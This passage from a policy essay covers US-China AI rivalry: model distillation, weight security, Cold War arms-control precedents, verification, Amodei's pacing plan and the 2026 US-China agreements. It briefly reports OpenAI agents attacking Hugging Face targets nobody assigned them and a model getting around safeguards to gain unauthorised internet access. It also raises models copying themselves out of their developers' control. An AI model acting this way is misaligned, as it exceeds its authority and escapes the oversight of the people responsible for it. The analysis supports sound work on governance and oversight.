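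The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has helped. An American official told Reuters, in an investigation republished by AsiaOne, that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither the agencies' advisory nor Anthropic's separate figures measure how much distillation contributed.

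Even a small number of good answers can be useful for distillation (training one model on another's output), so counting requests isn't enough to judge its effect. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had a second OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train a version of Alibaba's Qwen. They warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers dependent on others' breakthroughs.

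Distillation probably helps a good deal to keep China's lag short, but nobody has shown that it is the main cause. The delays to Chinese models this autumn don't settle the question, because Washington was also tightening chip controls. A better test would be to block most distillation for a year while China's chip supply stayed about the same. If the American official is right, the lag should then grow noticeably.

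Blocking distillation will be difficult, since 5,000 requests look like ordinary business. In April the White House promised to warn American companies about distillation, let them coordinate their defences and look for ways to hold foreign firms accountable, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that this would frighten Chinese laboratories. The September advisory supports that view, because the agencies described large-scale extraction continuing into the middle of the year. Companies can still make distillation slower and more expensive, especially if they warn each other about suspicious customers.

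### Guarding the weights while everything else leaks

The most likely mistake is to protect only the model weights. In 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained information about the company's technology. Better protection for the weights would not have prevented that. Companies' own AI tools create a newer weakness, because a coding assistant that can read the whole codebase may reveal restricted work to an employee who shouldn't see it.

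Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that a company might reasonably choose level 4 security for its weights and level 2 for its methods. That makes sense if a thief wants a model to use immediately. But in a rivalry that lasts for years, it leaves the methods exposed, and those would help China build its next several models.

Protecting one model's weights also delays competitors less than it seems to, because they can reach similar abilities without stealing the model. Anthropic judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release because of its hacking abilities. Five months later, according to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattack tools at a comparable level. The committee also found that American firms were helping to supply the data that trains Chinese models, which server security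 would not prevent.

A government with a limited budget should start with the cheap measures that cover all three kinds of leak, such as closing former staff's accounts and checking who large customers are. Expensive secure buildings for model weights can come later, but planning for them has to begin early.

### What strong security costs

Strong security slows research. At level 4, staff would face strict rules on foreign travel and could work remotely only from approved places. At level 5, they couldn't work remotely on protected methods at all, some might live on site, and nobody could belong to more than one of the most sensitive teams. This last rule would hinder AI researchers, who often need to combine ideas from several areas. The RAND experts mostly agreed about the need for such measures and the burden they would impose, but not about whether the protection was worth it.

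In the worked example based on Carlsmith's model, slowing research makes a developer safer only if capability research slows more than safety research. Dividing knowledge between teams could easily slow safety research more, because people looking for hidden goals in an AI model need to know how their colleagues trained it.

Security also limits what outsiders can see. Anthropic understandably publishes only a redacted version of its roadmap, because the full one could help attackers. In September it released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to Britain's AI Security Institute, although comparable American organisations got access, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Anthropic gave no reason, so the decision may not have been about security. The Trump administration hasn't published its AI security framework either, and groups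 on the left and right have asked for its release, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

Letting evaluators work inside the company would reduce the risk of theft, since the model wouldn't have to leave the building. Anthropic has promised a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support this. Evaluators would still need the freedom to publish their conclusions, or the public would have to rely on the company's account of what they found.

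The most dangerous side effect of tighter security is that it could make China suspicious. If American researchers stopped publishing, stopped travelling and started working in guarded buildings, Beijing would see several of the signs that an American analyst would treat as evidence of a state-led race in China. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think preventive war is especially plausible when a country can't credibly promise not to use AGI to dominate its rival. Washington could lower this risk by announcing what it was protecting and what limits applied to the work in those buildings. For example, it could disclose that a data centre exists while keeping a training method secret.

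A company that can't keep out Chinese spies may not keep out criminals either, and a thief gets the model without the staff who know its faults. Leaks arguably make the rivalry safer, because they keep either country from getting far ahead and let each see what the other is doing. But inspections could give Beijing some of the same reassurance without handing over the model.

### The four risk questions

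Security helps slow frontier AI development, since it slows the rival's copying and probably slows the country's own research a little. That benefit disappears if a government decides that a well-guarded lead makes it acceptable to race. Security also reduces dangerous uses by keeping powerful models away from people who would remove their safeguards. It is less effective against military use, because a military can use a model's outputs without stealing the model. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) reports that Chinese military researchers have trained defence systems on answers from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

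Ordinary security doesn't raise the risk of war, but a sudden move to security level 5 could frighten China's leaders. The strongest argument for acting early is that a government can relax a travel rule or publish a method later, but it can't get stolen weights back.

### Whether being first would be enough

Steven Adler, who worked on OpenAI's AGI readiness team, argues that even if the United States built AGI first, and safely, China could still build it later. He gives the example of a Chinese AI that could disrupt American nuclear command and control. It would endanger the United States even if it worked only a small percentage of the time and the American equivalent were more reliable.

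Adler concludes that a good outcome might require containment, which means stopping China from ever reaching certain capabilities. The United States would also need a way to verify that China had given up trying. China has the same interest in limiting American systems. Adler thinks getting China to yield might take a dominant lead, which the United States can't count on. Adler also thinks methods for checking that a country isn't building AGI need far more research.

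The argument convincingly counters the idea that reaching AGI first ends the contest. The United States had the atomic bomb to itself for only four years, and Soviet spies in the Manhattan Project helped shorten that period. Perfect security wouldn't have prevented a Soviet bomb, and it wouldn't prevent Chinese AGI, because China has capable developers of its own.

Adler's case for containment is weaker. Small annual risks do matter, since a 1 per cent chance of a successful attack each year would add up to about 18 per cent over 20 years. But a government considering such an attack would also face a 99 per cent chance of failure, which could bring nuclear retaliation. Deterrence might be enough, particularly if the United States isolated its command systems as Fearon describes. Adler also favours making the world less vulnerable to powerful AI, which would leave fewer capabilities to contain.

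Supporters of racing could answer that the winner would use its AGI to impose containment, but that would require a decisive advantage, which Fearon doubts the winner would have. Containment by agreement is more plausible for a few capabilities that no defence can handle, and much harder for AGI as a whole. To get such an agreement, Washington would have to let China inspect American laboratories too, including those it had just secured against spies.

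## Learning from weapons the Cold War rivals gave up

An agreement not to build some dangerous kind of AI would require two rivals to give up something that either could make. The United States and the Soviet Union did this several times while competing over almost everything else. They renounced germ weapons, nationwide missile defences and nuclear bombs in orbit, and the United States dropped a nuclear-powered missile without asking for anything in return. These cases show that enemies can hold back, but neither side badly wanted most of these weapons, and few people would say the same of AGI.

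### Biological weapons

By the late 1960s the United States had a large germ-weapons programme, including a factory in Arkansas that made the agents of diseases such as anthrax and tularaemia. In 1969 the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, asked for an immediate review of the programme, according to documents listed in the State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*. On 25 November President Richard Nixon renounced every method of biological warfare, confined research to defensive measures such as immunisation, and asked the Pentagon how to dispose of its stocks. He said he wanted policies based on "the facts as they are, rather than on our fears". State Department historians call the decision unilateral, since Moscow promised nothing in exchange.

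Germ weapons took days to work, depended on the weather and might infect the attacker's own troops. The United States also had nuclear weapons as a substitute. Nixon told his speechwriter William Safire that if anybody used germs against Americans, the United States would respond with nuclear weapons. But trials in the Pacific suggested that germ weapons could infect people over very large areas, at a fraction of the cost of a nuclear arsenal. Advisers such as the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson saw this as a reason to stop, because poorer countries could learn from American research how to make a weapon of mass destruction.

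The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, making and storing such weapons, opened for signature in 1972. Nixon sent it to the Senate that August (Byron 2012, *The Biological Weapons Convention*), and it took effect in 1975. The treaty has no inspectors. A government that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto any response.

The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug developer and eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, but the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, finally admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible. Ken Alibek, a former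 deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too.

The American renunciation held because the United States had its own reasons for it. It was genuine, but it didn't persuade the Soviet Union. Washington could risk being wrong about Soviet compliance because it relied on nuclear weapons for deterrence anyway.

### Missile defence

In the late 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union were building interceptors to shoot down nuclear missiles. An effective defence can frighten the other side, because a country that feels protected might be more willing to strike first. The rival can respond with more missiles and decoys, which usually cost less than the interceptors needed to stop them.

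The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of May 1972 barred the United States and the Soviet Union from deploying nationwide missile defences. It allowed each country two sites, with up to 100 interceptors per site, and a 1974 protocol cut this to one site. The Soviet Union kept its system around Moscow. The United States built one in North Dakota and shut it down within months of completing it.

Each side used satellites to check the other's compliance and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) points out that several later arms treaties contain the same promise. Missile defence needs enormous radars that take years to build, so cheating was hard to hide. In 1983 American satellites found a radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty didn't allow one. The Soviet government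 denied the violation for six years, then admitted it and took the radar down.

Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, argues that the treaty succeeded because people could support it for different reasons. Some wanted fewer weapons, some wanted a more stable balance, and others wanted an American advantage, which a treaty could provide by restricting the kinds of weapons in which the Soviet Union was strong. These supporters didn't need to agree on whether the rivalry should end.

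The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty lasted 30 years. President George W. Bush withdrew from it in June 2002, after six months' notice, because he wanted missile defences against smaller countries such as North Korea. The next day Russia abandoned START II, an agreement that would have banned land-based missiles with multiple warheads. In 2025 Trump ordered work on Golden Dome, a nationwide shield of the kind the treaty had prohibited.

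### Nuclear weapons in orbit

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans countries from putting nuclear weapons in orbit, on the Moon or anywhere else in space, though missiles may pass through space on their way to a target. An orbiting bomb was an unattractive weapon because it would pass over its target only at certain times, would be hard to repair and control, and might fall on the wrong country. A missile in a silo was cheaper, more accurate and always ready.

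Nobody inspects satellites for bombs before launch. The United States accepted this because a few hidden bombs would have changed little when both sides had hundreds of missiles on the ground.

Soviet engineers were meanwhile testing a missile that entered a low orbit and braked before completing a circuit. It could reach the United States over the South Pole, which American radars didn't cover. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, revealed the project weeks after the treaty took effect, but said it didn't violate the treaty because the weapon didn't complete an orbit and the tests had carried no nuclear warheads. The Soviet Union deployed 18 of these missiles from 1969. They were less accurate than ordinary ones, and American early-warning satellites soon removed much of the surprise. SALT II, an arms treaty that the United States never ratified, banned the missiles, and the Soviet Union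 retired them by 1983.

As far as anyone knows, no country has ever put a nuclear weapon in orbit. But the ban on doing so is under strain. In 2024 American officials said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to use against satellites. Russia denied this, and vetoed a UN resolution restating the ban.

### Project Pluto

Starting in 1957, engineers at the Livermore laboratory in California worked on Project Pluto, a cruise missile powered by a nuclear reactor. The reactor would heat incoming air and blast it out the back. The missile was meant to fly low at about three times the speed of sound and drop hydrogen bombs along its route. In May 1964, a full-scale engine ran for about five minutes in the Nevada desert. The Pentagon cancelled the project six weeks later.

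By then ballistic missiles could reach Moscow in half an hour, and the Soviet Union had no way to stop them. Pluto would have spread radiation over any allied countries it flew over, and nobody could find a safe place to test it in flight. The historian Gregg Herken found that Pentagon officials also thought the weapon too provocative, since the Soviet Union might feel it had to build its own.

The United States needed no treaty or inspectors to give up the project, and never revived it. But its decision didn't bind other countries, and the end of the ABM Treaty gave Russia a reason to build a weapon that the United States had considered pointless. In 2018 Vladimir Putin announced a Russian nuclear-powered cruise missile, which he presented as an answer to American missile defences. In October 2025 Russia said the missile had flown 14,000 kilometres.

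### Multiple warheads

The first arms limits left out the weapon that mattered most at the time, the missile with multiple warheads. Each warhead can be sent to a different target, so a country can multiply its arsenal without building new silos. The United States began flight-testing these missiles in August 1968, before the arms talks started. Each country then proposed a ban on terms that suited its own position. In 1970 the United States offered to ban both testing and deployment, but only with inspections on Soviet soil. The Soviet Union, which hadn't yet tested such a missile, offered to ban production and deployment but not testing.

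The interim agreement that accompanied the ABM Treaty in 1972 froze the number of missile launchers but did not limit warheads. The United States eventually placed three-warhead missiles in 550 silos, raising the number of warheads there from 550 to 1,650. The Soviet Union followed, and its largest missile carried up to ten warheads. Both sides then had more reason to fear a first strike, since one attacking missile could destroy several others in their silos.

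Satellite photos showed how many silos there were, but not how many warheads each missile carried. A ban on flight tests would have been easier to check, but it would have had to start before testing was finished. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about the consequences of putting multiple warheads on missiles.

### The attempt to control the atomic bomb

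In 1946 the United States proposed that an international authority own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity in the world, from uranium mines to reactors. Its experts doubted that inspectors could stop countries from using their own civilian plants for military purposes. Bernard Baruch presented the plan to the United Nations on 14 June as "a choice between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Lewis-Jones 2025, *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*).

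The United States proposed to keep its bombs until controls were working, while the Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned and destroyed first. Either plan would have required one country to be weaker for a time and trust the other to carry out the rest of the deal. The talks failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

The political scientist Matthew Rendall, who also co-wrote the paper on the triple risk of an AI race, studies this failure in *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026). In *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, a summary for a general audience, he writes that leading scientists called for international control of nuclear weapons, but President Harry Truman was only half persuaded and Stalin seems never to have considered it. Rendall calls this an example of the Collingridge dilemma, in which people don't agree that a technology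 is dangerous until armies, budgets and alliances already depend on it.

Rendall's other explanation is that nuclear weapons seem to make major war less frequent but far worse. If deterrence has a 0.5 per cent chance of failing each year, a president in office for eight years faces a risk of about 4 per cent, but the risk over a century is about 39 per cent. Each generation gets most of the benefit and leaves most of the danger to later ones. Rendall thinks the same could happen with AI if each step brings large gains and only a small added chance of disaster.

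The political scientist Florian Rabitz takes a similar view of new technologies in general. Uncertainty and unequal capabilities prevent strong agreements early on, and by the time those problems ease, societies depend on the technology. But that doesn't always happen. The United States gave up germ weapons after more than 25 years of work on them, because nothing important depended on them.

### What the cases have in common

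| Weapon | Military value | Substitute | Checking | Shared fear | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Low for a nuclear power | Nuclear weapons | Very poor | Some, mainly of their spread | The United States complied; the Soviet Union cheated |
| Nationwide missile defence | Doubtful | More missiles | Good, by satellite | Strong, of a costly arms race | Limits held for 30 years |
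| Bombs in orbit | Low | Missiles on the ground | Poor | Some | No known deployment, but a partial-orbit missile |
| Project Pluto | Low | Ballistic missiles | None needed | Some, of Soviet imitation | The United States stopped; Russia later built one |
| Multiple warheads | High | None as cheap | Good only before testing ended | Weak at first | Both countries deployed them |
| The atomic bomb | Very high | None | Possible only with great intrusion | Uneven | Control failed |

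In all four successes, the weapon had low military value and a good substitute. Only one had good verification. Countries can do without verification when cheating would gain them little, but they badly need it when the weapon is valuable. Shared fear helped, but it never led to restraint on a weapon that one side considered essential.

Six cases are too few to prove a rule, and four of them were included because somebody held back, which makes restraint look more common than it was. The same rivals built hydrogen bombs, intercontinental missiles and missile submarines without any agreement to forgo them. The successes may also exaggerate what treaties achieve, since countries that signed because they didn't want a weapon might have left it alone without a treaty.

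The count also depends on when it is made. In 1978 all four cases looked like successes. Since then the world has learned of the Soviet germ programme, the ABM Treaty has ended and Russia has flown a nuclear-powered missile.

### Why inspectors may learn too much

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain why rivals seldom solve the problem of cheating by letting inspectors in. Inspectors have to see enough to know that a country is complying, but whatever else they see may help their own government in a war or an arms race. If any access that would reassure one side would also endanger the other, no deal is possible.

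Their model can be put in simple terms. Let λ be the chance that a secret weapons effort succeeds in a given period, and τ the chance that the rival detects an effort that hasn't yet succeeded. *S* is the value that the deal creates, *G* is what the cheater gains by getting the weapon, and *k* is the cost of trying. If the future counts almost as much as the present, a deal can survive when:

(λ + τ(1 − λ))*S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*

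Suppose λ is 0.1, *S* is 10, *G* is 50 and *k* is 1. The temptation to cheat is then worth 4, and the rival needs at least a one-in-three chance of detecting it. If the weapon is twice as valuable, with *G* at 100, the temptation rises to 9 and the rival has to detect about 89 per cent of attempts. Spies and satellites may be enough for the lower detection rate, but the higher one will probably require inspectors, which creates the danger of revealing too much.

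Coe and Vaynman find this pattern between the world wars. The great powers limited battleships, which took years to build in open shipyards where spies could see them. They couldn't agree to limit aircraft, because a civilian factory could quickly switch to making bombers and only intrusive inspections would have detected the change. Britain resisted such inspections partly because they would have revealed how low its military stocks had fallen.

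In Iraq after 1991, the office that hid weapons work also handled Saddam Hussein's personal security. Letting inspectors into it, or into his palaces, would have helped the Americans who were trying to overthrow him. They took his refusals as a sign that he had weapons to hide.

The trade-off doesn't always prevent an agreement. In the early 1980s the United States demanded "anytime anywhere" inspections for a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, then realised that it couldn't accept them at its own factories. The 1987 treaty used narrower inspections and a sensor at one Soviet plant that showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Soviet leaders also concluded that inspections would embarrass their armed forces more than weaken them.

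Coe and Vaynman suggest that neutral inspectors, better remote sensing and more open societies would ease the problem. They give domestic politics less weight than some historians would like. They reply that hawks at home object mainly because inspections safe enough to allow aren't good enough to catch cheating. This argument is persuasive for missiles, but less so for the ABM Treaty, which ended without any dispute over inspection.

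### How AGI compares

AGI fails the test of low military value, at least in the minds of the people who would have to give it up. Governments act on what they believe, so a belief that AGI wins wars raises *G* in the model above, even if Fearon is right that AGI wouldn't be decisive between nuclear powers.

AGI's civilian value further weakens the comparison with these weapons. Countries could renounce germ weapons without giving up vaccines, and keep bombs out of orbit without giving up weather satellites, but banning AGI would also mean giving up medicines, scientific discoveries and economic growth. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue that civilian uses create the most trouble for arms control when they are hard to tell apart from military ones and the technology is deeply integrated into the economy. AI has both problems, since the same general model can write company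 software and plan an attack.

The condition about substitutes is more encouraging. Existing AI is useful to armies and companies, and nuclear weapons still deter invasion. A country that stopped short of AGI would keep both. But these substitutes are good enough only as long as leaders think AGI would add little to them, and in cyber defence leaders already have reason to think otherwise.

Some parts of AI development are easy to check and others are very hard. Large data centres are relatively easy to check, as battleships and missile silos were, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* expects that intelligence agencies already know where the large centres are. Training methods are harder to check and more like germ weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* attributes the failure to verify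 the Biological Weapons Convention to the number of governments and companies involved, the spread of research skills around the world, and the peaceful uses of most of the research. All three factors are also present in AI.

A treaty that limited chips alone could repeat the mistake of 1972, when negotiators counted launchers and ignored warheads. If better methods kept halving the compute needed for a given task every eight months, then after two years a developer could do work that once required eight times as many chips. Progress on these methods would probably slow if researchers had fewer chips for experiments, but negotiators couldn't assume it would stop.

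An AI agreement also becomes harder to sustain over time in a way that battleship agreements didn't. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a pause between a leader and a follower that starts six months behind. If only the leader stopped, the follower would need 12 months to catch up. Both keep adding compute during a pause, so after two years a follower that cheated would need only 5.74 months. In Gan's example, deterrence becomes too expensive once that time falls below 6.89 months, which happens after 18.9 months. The agreement could last 31.8 months if monitoring cost half as much, but it couldn't start if monitoring cost twice as much.

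These figures come from an illustrative scenario, and the dates change a good deal under different assumptions. The figures are also optimistic in one respect, because Gan counts the money and effort that monitoring takes but not the secrets that inspectors might learn. That omission matters more for AI than for missiles, because an inspector who saw how a company trained its best model could remember the method and share it at home.

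Fear of AI is more widely shared than fear of the atomic bomb was in 1946. American company leaders and the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal have both warned about losing control of advanced systems. A country that cheated on an AI agreement might become the first victim of its own system, which was not the main danger for a country that secretly built missiles. But that risk deters only a government that believes its own AI could escape control. Trump's reluctance to add guardrails suggests he, like Truman, is at most half persuaded.

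AGI as a whole therefore looks more like multiple warheads or the atomic bomb than like the weapons the superpowers gave up. Some narrower uses of AI are much more like the weapons they gave up. An AI system with the authority to launch nuclear weapons offers little that a human commander can't, and both sides have reason to fear the other's software. This makes it easier for Trump and Xi to promise to keep humans in charge of military AI decisions, as they have done, even though neither can check the other's compliance. AI built to design pathogens may also be easier to give up, since both countries have already renounced biological weapons.

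### Sharing safety technology with an enemy

Rivals can also reduce a danger without giving up anything. In the early 1960s the United States fitted some of its nuclear weapons with permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from arming a weapon without a code. A Pentagon official described them in a public speech in December 1962, partly so that the Soviet Union would hear about them. An unauthorised Soviet launch would have killed Americans, so the United States had a selfish reason to help the Soviet Union prevent one.

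Jeffrey Ding, whose diffusion theory explains how countries gain from new technologies, compares several such decisions in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024). He finds that complex safety technologies are harder to share than simple ones. A rival can benefit from a simple device once it knows that the device exists and roughly how it works. With a complex system, scientists from both countries have to work together long enough to pass on skills that nobody has written down, which requires trust.

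American dealings with China show how fragile those contacts are. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) traces them to the political opening of the early 1970s, after which China was eager to learn about nuclear safety and security. But the United States wouldn't share its weapon locks with China in the 1990s, and most contact between the weapons laboratories ended after a congressional committee accused China of stealing warhead designs. The two countries opened a nuclear security centre near Beijing in 2016. By 2026, according to NTI (2026), an American group that works on nuclear dangers, their rivalry had ended official cooperation on nuclear security, though experts still met at the centre that July.

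Rendall and colleagues think governments should share solutions to AI alignment, as the United States shared the idea of the locks, because no country gains when its rival loses control of an AI system. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) suggests that it may be safer to discuss risk management and incident reporting than technical methods. This caution is reasonable because, while a lock doesn't make a bomb more powerful, training a model to follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful to an army.

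Some alignment research is safer to share with a rival than other work. A test for whether a model is hiding its goals gives a rival little help in building a stronger model, and a report on how a system escaped its restrictions gives even less. The US government could publish both without a treaty. If Ding is right, sharing anything more complicated would depend on Chinese and American researchers who already know each other. Travel limits and tighter laboratory security are making those relationships harder to build.

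## Agreeing limits with a rival while competing

By December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to talk about AI, to warn each other of serious incidents and to keep humans involved in military decisions. Neither had promised the other to build anything more slowly. The table ranks six ways rivals can limit AI while still competing, from weakest to strongest. The last is a threat rather than an agreement.

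| Option | What a country does | What its rival has to check | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral pacing | Slows its own developers | Nothing, though proof would help to persuade it | A few voluntary delays by American companies |
| Incident hotline | Warns the rival of accidents | Nothing in advance | Agreed in September |
| Shared safety research | Publishes or exchanges methods | Whether the methods work | Mostly ordinary publication |
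| Agreed tests | Runs the same tests before using a model | That the tested model is the one in use | Not agreed |
| Verified limits on training | Stays below a cap on compute or speed | Chips, data centres and their use | Not agreed |
| Threatened sabotage | Threatens to wreck a dangerous project | How close the rival is to success | Neither country has declared it as policy |

### Amodei's plan for pacing

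Pacing means slowing frontier development, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. In his September essay, Amodei gave two reasons for it: AI had been helping to build its successors much faster since the summer, and the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had gone after targets nobody had assigned them. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

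His plan starts with embedded evaluators. An outside team such as METR would get long-term access to a company, similar to an employee's. It would check whether the company kept its safety promises, report incidents, and examine both the finished models and how they were trained. Bank regulators sometimes station supervisors inside banks in the same way. The rest of the plan depends on this step because outsiders need a way to verify a slowdown.

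Companies in democratic countries would also agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Governments would have to help, because competitors that jointly hold back a product may break antitrust law. Finally, the United States would seek agreements with China, as far as it could verify them, while keeping its chip controls.

On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) turned the plan into an outline for American legislation. Parekh explains that the legislation would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. They would have to assess a model's risks whenever they started training it or using it internally, as well as before release. Government or licensed private testers could block a release or a training run. Embedded evaluators would become compulsory, and companies couldn't go ahead with a model that passed certain capability thresholds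 without matching gains in safety and security.

The new idea is to limit how quickly companies can use AI to improve AI. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones, and a qualified agency could lengthen the wait. Amodei wants to prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their own successors without human intervention or understanding.

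Such a wait would delay progress by fewer days than it lasts, because researchers could keep using the previous model. Suppose the new model makes research one and a half times as fast. In 60 days, researchers using the old model do work that would have taken 40 days with the new one, so the company loses 20 days. With a 90-day wait, it loses 30. If the new model tripled the speed of research, a 60-day wait would delay the company by 40 days. The rule therefore has the most effect when AI contributes most to research, which is when an intelligence explosion would be closest. It would also use up a national lead more slowly than if research stopped during every wait.

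The word "significantly" is the weak point. A company could introduce a series of improvements, each too small to trigger the wait, so someone outside the company would have to decide when they added up to a new model.

### What Anthropic has bound itself to

Anthropic has promised much less than Amodei wants from Congress. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use the model for research on making future models more capable, though safety and security staff can use it immediately. Anthropic has also delayed the main training of its next model from November until at least January, to protect the weights better and improve alignment.

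Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. Dozens of technical staff have moved from building models to safety and security work, and more than 100 others are following. Embedded evaluators have also started work.

These are real changes, but no law requires Anthropic to keep them. Parekh notes that Amodei calls the voluntary steps experiments rather than permanent commitments. A listed company can't safely mislead investors about a delay, but it can still decide to end the delay.

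Amodei considers six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors didn't seem worried. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the shares rose about 7 per cent when the market opened.

The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the 14-day wait is almost worthless. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he calculates that if six more generations of models remained before humans lost control, the waits would add only 84 days. The actual delay would be shorter, because research would continue with older models during each wait. If each new model made research one and a half times as fast as the previous one did, the six waits would delay progress by 28 days. Häggström wants Anthropic to stop unconditionally, even if its competitors don't.

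The experiment could still be useful as a trial. Anthropic will have to decide which projects count as capability research and stop staff from using the new model on them. Legislators would learn a lot if the embedded evaluators published the disputed cases and any breaches.

OpenAI has moved in a similar direction. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that the company delayed training its most powerful models in September, after one got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access. On the day Amodei published his second essay, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared safety standards and evolving limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence.

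### What governments have agreed

On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Brockman signed for OpenAI, alongside the chief executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026) describes its contents in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Companies should:

- monitor their models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and make sure that models don't hack other systems;
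- have an internal team check that these controls work;
- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator check them as well;
- give an independent committee of the board the job of seeing that problems get fixed.

The signatories also promised to meet regularly to set standards. The accord allows for later laws but creates no new legal duties, and Trump called it "morally binding". It sets no limit on how fast companies develop AI and no penalty for breaking its terms. A company could satisfy the third point with an annual audit rather than with evaluators who work there every day. American developers have firmer duties in California, where the state law SB 53 requires the largest ones to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents.

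The Washington summit with Xi had ended three days earlier. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that Xi urged safeguards while Trump resisted curbs. In its fact sheet, the White House announced a regular dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next meeting by November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, as summarised in Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Both governments confirmed the channel and promised faster work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

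They didn't say which incidents would require a call or what the caller would have to disclose. A hotline is useful only if somebody answers it, and in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A short list of incidents that require a call would make it harder to excuse not answering. The list could start with an AI agent from one country breaking into systems in the other, or a model copying itself outside its developer's control.

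At their Shenzhen summit on 19 November, Trump and Xi agreed to set up "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). They discussed superintelligence without defining it. The only specific guardrail to emerge so far is a promise to keep humans involved in military decisions.

This promise covers more than an earlier understanding between the two countries, in which Joe Biden and Xi affirmed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But it is also vaguer. For example, a navy could say that a human is involved because an officer switched on a missile-defence system that morning.

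None of these three agreements is a treaty, and none has inspectors or penalties. The two countries currently have only political promises about what AI they build, while the November chip rule legally limits what the United States sells to China.

### How a country could check limits on training

Governments could check a cap on training compute much as they enforce chip controls. They would register each advanced chip when it left the factory and require its owner to report its location. A chip can help prove where it is by answering a signal from a trusted server. If the answer comes back within 10 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light.

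Satellite images and electricity records would help find undeclared data centres. At declared ones, inspectors could count the chips and measure the traffic between them, since a large training run needs many chips constantly exchanging data.

Export controls could lead to some of this equipment being built. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists three chip bills that Amodei supports. One is the Chip Security Act, which, as introduced in the Senate in 2025, would require exported chips to have a way of confirming their location.

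Counting chips would not reliably enforce a treaty banning training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations, a size the largest runs have already exceeded. An H200 running at 40 per cent of its top speed does about 790 trillion operations a second, so some 16,000 of them could finish such a run in 90 days. A cheat with 5,000 hidden H200s would need about 290 days. The site would use roughly 7 megawatts, which a large factory might also use. And 5,000 chips aren't hard to obtain, since CNAS's middle estimate is that about 140,000 were smuggled into China in 2024.

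If methods kept improving at the present rate, after two years a cheater could reach the same capability in only about 37 days. A treaty would therefore have to lower its cap regularly and track ever smaller groups of chips.

Amodei's speed limit would be even harder to check from outside. The same chips can run the same model for a bank or for an AI researcher, and inspectors couldn't distinguish the two uses from satellite images or power readings. They would need to see a company's records and talk to its staff. That is practical within one country, but the United States would be very unlikely to admit Chinese evaluators to Anthropic, because of the usual concern that inspectors may learn too much.

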